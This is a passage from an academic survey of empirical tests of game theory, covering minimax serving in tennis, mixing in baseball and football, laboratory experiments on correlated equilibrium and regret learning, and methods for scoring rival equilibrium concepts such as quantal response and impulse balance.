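The gain may also be overstated even before the receiver reacts. If points were independent, raising the chance of winning a game from 71 to 91.5 per cent would require winning about 71 per cent of points instead of 59, through better choice of direction alone. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate the gain. Suppose that three serves all win exactly 65 per cent of points, and we observe 100 of each. The serve with the best record will appear to win about 69 per cent on average. A plan based on it would seem to raise the chance of winning a game from 83 to 89 per cent, when the true gain is zero.

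Anderson and colleagues recognised this danger and tested their plans against 500 random variations of the estimated success rates. The plans still did well. However, they centred the variations on the same estimates they had used to build the plans, so any lucky streak in the data also affects the test. Choosing the plan from half of the matches and testing it on the other half would be more convincing.

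The rejection of equal win rates also depends on including muscle memory in the model. Without it, the test rejects equality for only two of the ten pairs. There is clear evidence of muscle memory in where players serve, but hardly any in whether the serves succeed. For the success rates, Anderson and colleagues' model-selection criterion favoured leaving it out for all ten pairs. They reply that a receiver who adjusts correctly would cancel its effect on success. That is reasonable, but it means that the receivers are playing well in the respect that the test depends on.

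Anderson and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Gauriot and colleagues, who compared left and right serves over a whole match. If a receiver covered the left too much after one kind of serve and too little after another, the server's win rates on the two sides could be equal over the match but unequal after each kind of serve. The field evidence is strong that win rates are equal on average among top men, but much less settled on whether they are equal at each score and after each sequence of serves. Where players go wrong, Anderson and colleagues think they respond sensibly to mistaken beliefs about which serves work, which is closer to the models of limited reasoning than to careless choice.

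### Decisive points

If the points in a tennis match are independent games, players shouldn't mix differently just because a point is important. *Minimax Under Pressure* tests this on the ten men with the most aces per match among leading players in 2010–2015. It defines pressure points as all tie-break points, break points (on which the server can lose the game), and points played at 0–30, 15–30, 30–30 or deuce (a tied score from which a player must win two points in a row).

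Serving from the left side of the court, John Isner won 72 per cent of ordinary points when he served wide and 65 per cent when he served down the middle, but he served wide only 38 per cent of the time and down the middle 56 per cent. On pressure points he served wide more often. Eight of the ten players similarly tended to save their better serves for pressure points. The joint test, which requires equal win rates at each level of pressure and the same serve proportions at both, rejected minimax play with 99 per cent confidence. Tests that ignored pressure rejected equal win rates at the 5 per cent level for only two players.

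A predictable habit on big points can hurt a player. In the 1980 Wimbledon final, John McEnroe split his serves from the left of the court about evenly between Björn Borg's forehand and backhand, but at 30–40 he sent only 20 per cent to the forehand. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Borg was moving far over to the backhand side before McEnroe served.

Saving a good serve may nonetheless be the best policy. If receivers get better at returning a serve the more they see it, a server should use it less on minor points than its win rate suggests and save it for important ones. *Minimax Under Pressure* acknowledges this possibility, which makes its result stronger evidence against treating every point as a separate game than against equilibrium in the match as a whole. The study also pools matches against different opponents. They are all similarly ranked right-handers with two-handed backhands,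 but some will still return better than others. Strong returners create more pressure points, so a server who uses a different mixture against them will seem to be reacting to pressure.

Players may also do the reverse and hide their knowledge until it matters. Gauriot and colleagues point to Agassi's account of reading Boris Becker's serve from the position of Becker's tongue. A player with such an advantage should use it sparingly so that the opponent doesn't discover it, and sparing use barely changes the averages that researchers test.

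### Baseball and American football

Baseball pitchers and football coaches also have to be unpredictable, and their leagues record so many decisions that low statistical power is not a concern. Kenneth Kovash and Levitt (2009) examined more than three million baseball pitches and about 125,000 National Football League plays. They concluded that pitchers threw too many fastballs, that football teams passed too seldom, and that both switched too often between their options. Emara and colleagues (2017) also found that football teams alternated too much between running and passing. Vivek Bhattacharya and Greg Howard (2022) found that baseball pitchers mix their pitches but that payoffs differ significantly between types of pitch.

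Baseball and football are harder to model than tennis. A pitch affects the count of balls and strikes and may tire the pitcher's arm, and a run that gains no ground may set up a successful pass later. Differences in immediate payoff can therefore be consistent with good play, so they are weaker evidence against equilibrium than unequal win rates in tennis would be. Excessive switching is harder to reconcile with equilibrium, although it too could be correct if one play affects the next. High stakes also don't guarantee good decisions. The economist David Romer showed in 2006 that professional football teams were choosing badly on fourth down, when they must either kick or risk losing the ball. That choice involves far less guesswork about the opponent than choosing a pitch does.

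### Experts in the laboratory

If professionals have learned a general skill of mixing, they should also mix well in an unfamiliar game. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) invited professional soccer players and college students to play zero-sum games in a laboratory, beginning with one with the same structure as a penalty kick. They reported that the professionals played very close to equilibrium.

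Other researchers soon disputed this. Levitt, John List and David Reiley (2010) ran similar games with students, bridge professionals, leading poker players and American professional soccer players, and none of the four groups came close to minimax play. In the same year Wooders re-examined Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data and argued that the professionals had not played the equilibrium. Those who used an action too often in the first half of the session tended to use it too rarely in the second, so their overall proportions were closer to equilibrium than independent choices would usually produce. Wooders found the play of the students in the same data more consistent with the theory in this respect.

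Players who even out their choices over a session make the same mistake as people who invent coin flips, and an opponent who has kept count can predict the correction. Sardinian Morra players lost their advantage over students outside their own game, which suggests that sporting skill might not carry over to the laboratory. A goalkeeper's or server's skill may depend on cues from a particular opponent and a particular movement, which a laboratory game removes.

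Expertise in reasoning doesn't transfer reliably either. Levitt, List and Sally Sadoff (2011) had expert chess players play the centipede game, whose equilibrium comes from reasoning backwards from the last move. Chess players are practised at this kind of reasoning, but they played much as students do.

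## Whether people reach correlated equilibria

We can't learn from card games, tennis or penalty kicks whether people play correlated equilibria, because correlated and Nash equilibrium predict the same play in a two-player zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium. Experimenters have therefore turned to games such as Chicken, where correlation can help both players. In most of these experiments a computer acts as the mediator, and players are free to ignore its recommendations.

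### Whether players trust each other to obey

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, used a version of Chicken in which both drivers get 3 if they crash and 39 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 9 and the other gets 48. A quarter of the time the computer recommended that both swerve. Otherwise it told one driver, picked at random, to swerve and the other to drive on. If both drivers always obeyed, they would average 31 points each, about 10 more than in the mixed equilibrium. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) reports that Cason and Sharma's subjects followed roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations and earned much more than in the mixed equilibrium, though less than 31.

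Cason and Sharma emphasised that players were reluctant to follow some recommendations, which the payoffs may explain. A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other driver has heard "drive on" with probability 0.6. If the other is certain to obey, swerving yields an average of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 39 = 21 and driving on yields 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 48 = 21, so the driver gains nothing by obeying. If the other driver occasionally disobeys both kinds of recommendation, driving on becomes slightly better.

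Cason and Sharma tested whether such doubts mattered by replacing one driver with a robot that always followed its recommendation. The human drivers then followed their own recommendations more often. To check whether this was because no other person's money was at stake, Cason and Sharma ran a further treatment in which another person received the robot's earnings. The subjects still played the correlated equilibrium. Cason and Sharma concluded that people disobey because they aren't sure what others will do and expect, not because of how they feel about others' payoffs.

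### Four kinds of advice

The subjects may also have followed the recommendations just because doing so led to higher payoffs. Duffy and Feltovich separated these explanations by comparing four devices in a Chicken game. If both drivers swerve, each gets 7. If only one swerves, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 9. If neither swerves, they crash and get nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, drivers swerve 60 per cent of the time and earn 5.4 on average.

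| Device | Both drive on (%) | One swerves (%) | Both swerve (%) | Average payoff if both obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 67 | 33 | 6.33 |
| Nash | 0 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| Bad | 20 | 80 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Very good | 0 | 20 | 80 | 6.8 |

The first three devices are correlated equilibria. The "very good" device isn't, because a driver who hears "swerve" knows the other driver will almost certainly swerve too, and does better by driving on.

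Subjects played many rounds against changing opponents. In half of the rounds they received no recommendations, and they played roughly the mixed equilibrium. With recommendations, they followed the good and Nash devices more often than the bad and very good ones. If they had only wanted to please the experimenter, they would have followed all four equally often, and if they had wanted the highest joint payoff, they would have followed the very good device most. They still followed nearly every kind of recommendation more often than chance would predict, so they may also have been obeying to some extent.

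Forges and Ray report that subjects followed about 75 per cent of recommendations from the good device and 53 per cent from the bad one. The bad device is also a correlated equilibrium, so this isn't evidence, as they take it to be, that people ignore devices that aren't correlated equilibria. The result is a problem for the theory, which gives a player the same kind of reason to follow either device. Chance explains only about 5 of the 22 points, because a driver who ignored all advice and swerved 60 per cent of the time would match 53 per cent of good recommendations and 48 per cent of bad ones.

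Lack of trust could explain the difference. In this game, driving on is the better choice if the other driver swerves at least 60 per cent of the time. Suppose the other driver follows every recommendation with the same probability f. Under the good device, a driver who hears "drive on" knows that the other has heard "swerve", so obeying is the better choice if f is at least 60 per cent. A driver who hears "swerve" should always obey, because the other is equally likely to have heard either recommendation and so swerves half the time, whatever f is.

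Under the bad device, a driver who hears "drive on" knows that the other has heard "swerve" with probability 2/3. The other then swerves with probability (1 + f)/3, which is at least 60 per cent only if f is at least 80 per cent. If people expect others to follow advice about three times in four, following advice raises their expected payoff under the good device but not under the bad one. Subjects could therefore have rejected the bad device even if they didn't care that it lowered average payoffs.

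### Measuring obedience

John Bone, Michalis Drouvelis and Indrajit Ray began a similar series of experiments in 2013. Forges and Ray describe a later version, which also involved Gürgüç. Each driver got 2 in a crash and 14 if both swerved. If only one swerved, that driver got 11 and the other got 17. In one treatment, the computer privately recommended the three outcomes without a crash with equal probability. A driver whose opponent obeys expects to gain 3 by obeying either recommendation. Yet the subjects followed "swerve" 75 per cent of the time and "drive on" only 65 per cent.

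The lower rate, for "drive on", is better evidence that subjects followed the advice. In the mixed equilibrium of this game, drivers swerve 75 per cent of the time, so subjects who ignored the advice and played that equilibrium would have seemed to follow "swerve" just as often. But they would have driven on only 25 per cent of the time after hearing "drive on", and the observed rate was 65 per cent.

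Advice should be easiest to follow in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. A public coin toss can decide between the two, and neither player can gain by ignoring it if they expect the other to follow it. According to Friedman and colleagues, Bone and colleagues found that pairs coordinated more in a symmetric version of this game than in Chicken. How often both players gave way also varied across other versions with different payoffs for that outcome. Forges and Ray interpret this as a sign that people who disobey the advice are trying to cooperate.

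*Coordination via correlation* (Duffy, Lai and Lim, 2017) compared recommendations that named an action with coded messages that had no meaning at first. More subjects coordinated with the plain recommendations, especially when they met a new partner in each round. A fixed pair can agree on what a code means through experience, but players who keep changing partners need messages they all understand from the start.

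Nejat Anbarci, Nick Feltovich and Mehmet Gürdal (2018) varied how unequal the two coordinated outcomes were. Forges and Ray report that people followed recommendations less often when the outcomes were more unequal and when they lost less by disobeying. Quantal response equilibrium would predict the second effect, but in a correlated equilibrium the size of the loss from disobeying makes no difference.

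Some experiments also encourage obedience directly. Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, had people choose one of three driving routes 100 times. The computer recommended a route and showed a rating of its past advice, based on reviews by earlier participants and the current one. The other drivers were simulated. Across 33 participants, people were much more likely to follow the advice when the rating was higher, and by the end they nearly always followed it. However, Zhu and Savla told participants to follow the advice in proportion to its rating, and paid them more for choosing as earlier participants had. The experiment shows that a system can build a good reputation, but it's weak evidence that people would obey for their own reasons.

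### Refusing to commit

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players accept a device before they know what it will choose. Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash versus coarse correlation*, tested this with Moulin and Vial's game, reducing its payoffs of 7 to 5. The game's only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, (Top, Left), which gives each player 3. The device chose (Top, Left), (Middle, Centre) or (Bottom, Right) with equal probability, which gave each player an average of 3.33. If only one player accepted, the computer drew that player's action from the device and the other player chose freely.

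Both players accepted in only 31 of 480 pairings, or 6.5 per cent, and individuals accepted 22 per cent of the time. Acceptance fell over the 20 rounds. In the 305 pairings where neither player accepted, they played the Nash equilibrium 78 per cent of the time. When players kept the same partners throughout, both accepted in 9.2 per cent of pairings, which was not significantly higher. Three other sets of payoffs gave similar results.

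Aversion to risk or unequal outcomes is unlikely to explain why so few people accepted the device. Georgalos and colleagues offered other people a choice between £3 for certain and an equal chance of £2, £3 or £5, and these people chose the lottery 71 per cent of the time. They chose it 66 per cent of the time when it also determined another person's payment, with one getting £5 whenever the other got £2.

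The refusals are easier to explain by what players expected of each other. Accepting earns 3.33 on average if the partner also accepts, but only 1.67 if the partner refuses and plays the equilibrium action. Refusing and playing the equilibrium action earns 2.67 if the partner accepts and 3 if the partner refuses. Accepting is better only if the partner is at least two-thirds likely to accept. People accepted 22 per cent of the time, so refusing was the better choice, and its advantage grew as acceptance fell. Both players refusing is a Nash equilibrium of the game with the device added.

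Georgalos and colleagues also used the same device to give recommendations that players could ignore. When the computer recommended (Top, Left), the pairs played it in 145 out of 163 cases. When it recommended one of the other two outcomes, the pairs still played (Top, Left) in 67 per cent of cases. Players mostly ignored this bad advice, as the theory predicts.

### Designing the mediator

In all these experiments, someone who knew the theory designed the device. Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, asked 100 students to design one instead. The students coloured each half of 24 balls red or blue. The computer drew a ball and gave each of two robot players the colour of one half as its recommendation. The robots followed the recommendations only if doing so was in their interest. If they followed all of them, the student earned the lower of the two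 robots' average payoffs, so the best device was both efficient and fair. Students had five attempts at each of five games and learned after each attempt whether the robots had followed the recommendations.

| Game | Students who found the best device (%) |
|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 79 |
| Matching pennies | 73 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 37 |
| Chicken, second version | 30 |
| Chicken, first version | 18 |

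Chance can't explain these successes, because each game had 2,925 possible devices. The students had little trouble with randomising or with correlating recommendations. They found it harder when the robots would not stick to the fairest and most efficient outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rational player will defect whatever the device recommends, but by the fifth attempt the average student's device recommended mutual defection only about half the time.

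In Chicken, the most common first device told both drivers to swerve every time. This is an extreme form of the "very good" device that Duffy and Feltovich's subjects were reluctant to follow. The students learned from the robots' refusals, and in the first version of Chicken the share whose devices were correlated equilibria rose from 37 per cent on the first attempt to 93 per cent on the fifth. But many overcorrected, and their devices told both drivers to swerve together less often than the robots would have accepted. Several settled for a coin toss between the two outcomes in which only one driver swerves.

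Most people could therefore design something like a traffic light, but few found the subtler device that makes correlated equilibrium better than a coin toss. Five attempts may be too few to find it, and people setting up a real institution can copy one that already works.

### Talking before playing

Players can also coordinate without a mediator. Diego Moreno and John Wooders (1998) ran a one-shot, three-player version of matching pennies. Two of the players are partners, who each win 1 if all three players choose the same side of the coin and lose 1 otherwise. The third player loses 2 when the partners win and wins 2 when they lose. If all three toss coins independently, which is a Nash equilibrium, the partners win a quarter of the time. If the partners secretly agree on heads or tails by tossing a single coin, they win half the time.

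Before playing, each player could send written messages to either of the others or to both. Duffy and Feltovich report that the partners' choices were then highly correlated, so the mixed Nash equilibrium described the outcomes poorly. A refinement of correlated equilibrium that also rules out any outcome a group of players could profitably agree to abandon did best. The result supports Nau and McCardle's point that private talk can replace a mediator. The partners had no conflict of interest, though, so they had every reason to keep their agreement. Friedman and colleagues also cite a 2019 voting experiment by Thomas Palfrey and Kirill Pogorelskiy that found support for correlated equilibrium when voters could talk within their own party.

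Timothy Cason, Tridib Sharma and Radovan Vadovič (2020) asked subjects to predict the outcomes of games that other people had played without a correlating device. Many predicted that the two players' choices would be correlated, though less often for some prisoner's dilemmas than for games like Chicken and some coordination games.

These predictions can be reasonable even though the players had no contact with each other. An observer who is sure that the players share a convention, but doesn't know which one, will expect their choices to be correlated, as in Aumann's business-school example. This correlation is in the observer's beliefs, so the experiment supports Aumann's interpretation of probabilities as beliefs but doesn't show that the players themselves reached a correlated equilibrium.

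### Learning from regret

Friedman and colleagues tested whether shared experience can replace the mediator, as it does in the theory of regret matching. Their 274 subjects played either Chicken or the 3×3 game in which both players want to avoid the diagonal. Each subject played eight 50-period matches, with the same partner throughout a match.

The screen showed a bar next to each action. In the counterfactual treatment, the bars showed what each action would have earned on average in the periods when the player had chosen their current action. In the average treatment, each bar showed what that action had earned when the player had used it. Players with low information saw little besides the bars and their own past choices and payoffs. Players with high information also saw their own payoff table and their partner's past choices and payoffs.

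The computer calculated the regrets, so the experiment can show whether people respond to regret, but not whether they would track it on their own. Friedman and colleagues analysed the last 30 periods of each match, when the regrets had become less erratic.

In their version of Chicken, a crash pays 100 each and swerving together pays 500 each. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 200 and the other gets 600. The table gives the percentage of periods that ended in each outcome:

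| Information and display | Crash | Column swerves | Row swerves | Both swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, counterfactual | 7 | 40 | 45 | 7 |
| Low, average | 12 | 22 | 27 | 39 |
| High, counterfactual | 17 | 12 | 14 | 58 |
| High, average | 23 | 18 | 16 | 44 |

With these payoffs, a distribution is a correlated equilibrium exactly when a crash and both drivers swerving are each no more likely than either outcome in which only one driver swerves. Only the first group meets this condition, and most of its pairs settled into one of the two pure Nash equilibria, in which the same driver always swerves. Correlated equilibrium therefore adds nothing to Nash equilibrium as an explanation.

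Friedman and colleagues consider the second group's play similar to the equilibrium they were aiming for, in which each of the three safe outcomes has probability 1/3. It does look similar, but both drivers swerved too often for it to be a correlated equilibrium. The violation is small, because always driving on would have gained Row only about 12 points per period, on an average of about 390. Levine would see this as an approximate equilibrium. In the third group, Row could have gained about 44 points per period by always driving on.

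The display probably explains the difference between the first two groups. If both drivers have been swerving, the counterfactual bars show each that driving on would have paid 600 instead of 500. The average bars show only what driving on has paid so far, including in crashes.

More information led people to cooperate rather than play a correlated equilibrium. Cooperating may be rational, because the theory here treats each period as a separate game, while these pairs played together for 50 periods. If a driver breaks an agreement to swerve, the partner can drive on for the rest of the match. The driver must then either swerve and get 200 or crash and get 100. Cooperating until near the end can therefore be part of a Nash equilibrium of the whole match. Friedman and colleagues had used the low-information treatment to discourage such strategies.

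### Avoiding the diagonal

In the 3×3 game, cooperation is much less of a distraction because every outcome off the diagonal pays the two players a total of 300. With low information and counterfactual bars, the percentage of periods in each cell was:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Middle | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Bottom | 18 | 17 | 6 |

Players landed on the diagonal 15 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent in the Nash equilibrium. They averaged about 128 points each, compared with 100 in the Nash equilibrium and the 150 a mediator could achieve. These frequencies satisfy all 12 inequalities that define a correlated equilibrium. In the other three groups, players landed on the diagonal between 16 and 22 per cent of the time, and every diagonal cell was less common than every other cell. Friedman and colleagues' simulated players almost never did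 so, which suggests that people made more errors than the models, but people clearly didn't choose independently.

That is strong evidence against Nash equilibrium as a description of repeated play between the same two people. It is weaker evidence for regret matching, because any player who watches a partner's past choices and tries to respond to them will avoid the diagonal some of the time, as long as the partner doesn't change too often.

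Averages over many pairs may hide what each pair did, as in O'Neill's card game. Friedman and colleagues therefore checked how many pairs earned average payoffs that some correlated equilibrium could produce:

| Information and display | Chicken (%) | 3×3 game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low, counterfactual | 57 | 43 |
| Low, average | 36 | 20 |
| High, counterfactual | 17 | 35 |
| High, average | 28 | 29 |

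They compared these percentages with the share of all possible payoffs that a correlated equilibrium could produce, which is 27 per cent in Chicken and 11 per cent in the 3×3 game. By this standard, both low-information groups did well in Chicken, and all four groups did well in the 3×3 game.

The 11 per cent standard is too lenient. In the 3×3 game, a pair's payoffs fit a correlated equilibrium exactly when each player got the 200 in at least a third of the periods. Two people who mixed evenly and independently, as in the Nash equilibrium, would do this by chance in about 24 per cent of 30-period stretches. Pairs with counterfactual bars did so clearly more often, but pairs with average bars did not. Friedman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by counting the pairs whose payoffs were close to the Nash payoffs. Counterfactual bars were the only condition in which more pairs fell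 in the correlated equilibrium region than in an equally large region around the Nash payoffs.

Even in the best group, more than half of the pairs had payoffs that don't fit any correlated equilibrium. Most of these pairs may have needed more time. The theorem about regret matching describes long-run behaviour, and Friedman and colleagues' simulated pairs were also lopsided after hundreds of periods. The theory therefore predicts the average behaviour of many pairs better than that of any one pair over a match of realistic length.

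### What people did with their regrets

Friedman and colleagues then analyzed individual choices. In seven of the eight groups, players were more likely to switch to an action when their regret for not having played it was larger. The exception was the Chicken group with high information and counterfactual bars, where both drivers swerved most often. These players could see that driving on would have paid more, but they kept swerving.

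People's choices also differed from regret matching because most subjects responded to how much worse an action would have done, which the rule ignores. But between a quarter and a half of the players in each 3×3 group responded less strongly to negative regrets than to positive ones.

Regret matching also assumes inertia, a tendency to repeat the last action. The players in Chicken had a lot of it, but those in the 3×3 game had almost none beyond what their regrets explained. If people switch more readily than the rule assumes, this might help explain why they landed on the diagonal more often than the simulated players did. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not cover players who switch this readily. People in the 3×3 game still came close to a correlated equilibrium on average, so the tendency to avoid regret may matter more than the exact rule.

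## Which concept best predicts behaviour

Most of the experiments so far tested one theory at a time. With enough data almost any exact prediction will fail such a test, so a rejection doesn't show whether another theory would do better. Some researchers have therefore scored several theories on the same choices. Which theory predicts best depends partly on how they measure error.

### Measuring error

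Selten and Chmura published the best-known comparison in 2008. One of their games shows how much the measure matters:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Bottom | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top 9.1 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 90.9 per cent. The subjects played Top 7.9 per cent of the time and Left 69.0 per cent. Selten and Chmura measured fit by the squared distance between prediction and observation, which here is (0.091 − 0.079)² + (0.909 − 0.690)² = 0.048. Nearly all of that distance comes from the prediction for Column.

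Levine defended approximate equilibrium with a measure he and Fudenberg proposed in 1997, which counts the money players lose rather than their distance from equilibrium. Given how Row players behaved, Column earned 8.92 points on average from Left and 8.79 from Right, so playing Right 31 per cent of the time lost Column only 0.04 points a round. Row earned 6.9 points from Top and 9.31 from Bottom, so playing Top 8 per cent of the time lost Row 0.19 points a round. Row was one percentage point from equilibrium and lost more than four times as much as Column, who was 22 percentage points away.

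Statisticians often prefer likelihood, the probability that a theory gave to the choices people actually made. In the 320 game, Nash equilibrium gives each of Row's choices a probability of 0.5, while logit equilibrium with λ = 1 gives Top 0.84 and Bottom 0.16. Since 96 per cent of Goeree and Holt's Row subjects chose Top, the geometric average of the probabilities that logit equilibrium gave their choices is 0.79, against 0.5 for Nash equilibrium. For Column's choices, Nash equilibrium does slightly better, at 0.64 against 0.60. If a theory gives a choice zero probability, one person making that choice reduces the likelihood of the whole data set to zero. Nash equilibrium gives zero probability to a claim of 181 in the traveler's dilemma, so researchers have to add some error to the theory before they can score it this way.

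Adjustable parameters always improve the fit if the researcher chooses them to suit the data being scored. The fair test is to estimate the parameters from some of the data and score the predictions on the rest.

Completeness measures a theory's error on a scale from random guessing to the best possible prediction. Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan described it in a 2022 article. If guessing has an error of 0.10, the best available model 0.02 and a theory 0.06, the theory is 50 per cent complete, because it removes half of the error that the best model removes.

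### Twelve games in Bonn

Selten and Chmura had 864 students at the University of Bonn each play one of twelve games for 200 rounds. The students played in groups of eight, four in each role, with a random opponent from the group in every round. All twelve games had two actions per player and no equilibrium in pure strategies. In six of them, the two players' payoffs added up to a constant.

Selten and Chmura compared five concepts: Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium with one λ for all the games, the two kinds of sampling equilibrium, and Selten's own impulse balance equilibrium. Impulse balance equilibrium assumes that people look back at each round and ask what the other action would have earned. If it would have earned more, the difference is an impulse towards that action. In equilibrium, each player's expected impulses in the two directions are equal.

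In the 320 game, a Row player who plays Top and meets Right feels an impulse of 40 towards Bottom. One who plays Bottom and meets Left feels an impulse of 280 towards Top. With p as the probability of Top and q as the probability of Left, Row's impulses balance when

40p(1 − q) = 280(1 − p)q.

Column's impulses are 40 in both directions, which gives pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), or p + q = 1. The solution is p = √7/(1 + √7), so Row plays Top 73 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 27 per cent. The full theory also counts losses double, where a loss is any payoff below the amount a player can guarantee with a fixed action. In the 320 game that amount is 40 cents, which is also the lowest possible payoff for both players, so the doubling has no effect.

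For the first Bonn game, the theories predict these percentages:

| | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 9 | 91 |
| Action-sampling, 7 observations | 6 | 66 |
| Payoff-sampling, 6 trials of each action | 7 | 64 |
| Impulse balance | 7 | 58 |
| Observed | 8 | 69 |

Across all twelve games, Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff-sampling, action-sampling, quantal response and Nash equilibrium. The average squared distance from the groups' frequencies was 0.032 for Nash equilibrium and 0.010 for impulse balance. About 0.006 of each figure is variation between groups playing the same game, which no theory that predicts one point per game can remove. After subtracting that variation, the Nash prediction was typically about 16 percentage points from average play and the impulse balance prediction about 6. Nash equilibrium predicted the second hundred rounds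 better than the first, but it came last in both.

The six other games were copies of the constant-sum games with a bonus added. Row got the bonus whenever Column played Right, and Column got it whenever Row played Top. Neither player can affect their own bonus, so best responses do not change, and Nash, quantal response and action-sampling equilibrium all predict no change in play. In the copy of the first game, however, Row played Top 14 per cent of the time, up from 8, and Column played Left 56 per cent of the time, down from 69. Both changes gave the other player the bonus more often. Selten and Chmura made the comparison because subjects in a pilot experiment had often reported trying to cooperate.

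### The correction and the reply

Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reanalysed the data and corrected several errors. They agreed that Nash equilibrium clearly fitted worst, but found that the other four concepts fitted about equally well.

Quantal response equilibrium probably did poorly in 2008 because its λ was too high. In the first game, the prediction was 7 per cent Top and 88 per cent Left, barely different from Nash equilibrium. That corresponds to a λ of about 8.7, at which players almost never make a costly mistake. With λ = 1, the prediction is 4 per cent Top and 63 per cent Left, and its squared distance from average play falls from 0.037 to 0.005. Selten and Chmura had noticed that their λ was high and attributed this to the variety of the games.

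Selten and Chmura, now writing with Sebastian Goerg, accepted the corrections but disputed that the four remaining concepts were indistinguishable. In their new tests, both kinds of sampling equilibrium predicted behaviour better than quantal response equilibrium over all the games, and no comparison favoured quantal response. Impulse balance did better than the sampling concepts in the games with a bonus and worse in the constant-sum games, with no significant difference overall.

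They also disagreed about why impulse balance does well. Brunner and colleagues pointed out that it includes loss aversion, and that in data from other experiments the three rival concepts predicted better than impulse balance once they included loss aversion too. Selten, Chmura and Goerg replied that in the twelve Bonn games, adding loss aversion worsened the predictions of the two sampling concepts and Nash equilibrium, and made no overall difference to those of quantal response. Loss aversion therefore can't be the whole explanation.

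The parameters are a more serious problem for all the models that have them. Across Brunner and colleagues' four sets of estimates, the best λ ranged from 0, which means random choice, to 3.62, and the best sample size for action-sampling ranged from 1 to 12. Brunner and colleagues thought that the lack of a parameter made impulse balance less suitable for empirical work. Selten, Chmura and Goerg thought it made the theory more suitable, because a theory without parameters makes its prediction before the data arrive. They seem to be right, because if the sample size describes memory, it shouldn't change from seven in one experiment to one in the next.

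Four quite different theories predict behaviour in this kind of game much better than Nash equilibrium does, and there is no strong reason to prefer any one of them. These findings are solid, but they cover only people who meet a random opponent each round. Selten and Chmura suggested that two people who play each other a hundred times would worry more about being predictable and might come closer to minimax play.

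### Averages and individuals

A theory can predict a group's average without describing anyone in the group. In *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012) used the Bonn data again to compare learning rules that people might follow from round to round, including action-sampling, which uses a random sample of the opponents' past choices, and impulse matching. In impulse matching, the chance of choosing an action is proportional to the total of all past impulses towards it, much like the rules based on regret. The comparison also included simple reinforcement, where the chance depends on the total an action has earned, and a more elaborate rule called self-tuning EWA. This rule scores each action by combining what it earned when chosen with what it would have earned when not chosen, and gives the past less weight when opponents seem to be changing.

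In simulated groups of eight, impulse matching and action-sampling came closest to the real groups' frequencies. Self-tuning EWA was best at predicting each of the 864 people's next choice from their own history, and impulse matching came second. Only these two rules beat a benchmark based on the overall frequency with which people chose each action. The rules that best reproduce group frequencies are therefore not always the best at predicting individual choices.

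### When quantal response can fit anything

Researchers often judge quantal response equilibrium by how closely it fits a single game at the best-fitting λ. This is an easy test when each player has two actions, because there are only two numbers to predict and, as Selten and Chmura put it, choosing λ separately for each game "does half the job".

Without the logit formula, the test can be empty, as Haile and colleagues proved. In the 320 game, for example, 96 per cent of Row subjects chose Top, so Right paid Column 36.8 cents more than Left, but 16 per cent of Column subjects chose Left. Suppose that Column misjudges the value of Left by +42 cents with probability 0.16 and by −8 cents otherwise. The errors average zero, and Column chooses Left exactly 16 per cent of the time. Bottom paid Row 11.2 cents less than Top, and errors of +24 cents with probability 0.04 and −1 cent otherwise make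 Row choose Bottom exactly 4 per cent of the time. This is a quantal response equilibrium that fits the data perfectly. But if Column had chosen Left 90 per cent of the time, errors of +40 cents with probability 0.9 and −360 cents otherwise would have fitted just as well. The proof still holds if the errors must be independent across actions, or if they must have the same distribution for every action.

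In answer to an early draft by Haile and colleagues, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proposed a restriction to "regular" responses. It rules out the case in which 90 per cent choose Left, because Left was the worse action. Haile and colleagues preferred tests that use several games. If people's errors have the same distribution in related games with two actions, an action cannot become less common when its advantage in expected payoff rises from one game to the next.

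Goeree and Holt's three versions of matching pennies pass this test. Each gap is the average payoff of Top minus Bottom for Row, or of Left minus Right for Column, given how the other side played:

| Row's prize | Row's gap (cents) | Top (%) | Column's gap (cents) | Left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | −4.8 | 8 | 33.6 | 80 |
| 80 | −1.6 | 48 | 1.6 | 48 |
| 320 | 11.2 | 96 | −36.8 | 16 |

For both players, the larger the gap, the more common the action.

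The logit formula with a single λ fails on the same data. Bland and Turocy (2024) compare two ways of estimating λ. One finds the λ whose equilibrium best matches the data. It cannot match Row's choices in the 320 game, because the predicted frequency of Top never exceeds about 85 per cent. The other calculates each action's average payoff from the opponents' actual choice frequencies, then fits the formula to each player's choices. With payoffs in units of 40 cents, Column's choices imply a λ of about 1.7 in the 44 game and 1.8 in the 320 game, while Row's choices imply about 20 and 11. Row players acted as if much more was at stake than the gap of 5 or 11 cents between their two actions' average payoffs. They most likely overestimated the gap, as a level-1 player who expected Left half the time would. That is evidence against correct beliefs, but not against noisy choice.

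### Scoring a theory that predicts a range

M equilibrium drops the assumption that beliefs are correct, but it predicts a set of frequencies, so squared distance is not a suitable measure of its accuracy. A suitable measure, which Selten proposed in 1991, is the share of observations inside the predicted set minus the share of all possibilities that the set covers, so a theory that allows everything scores zero.

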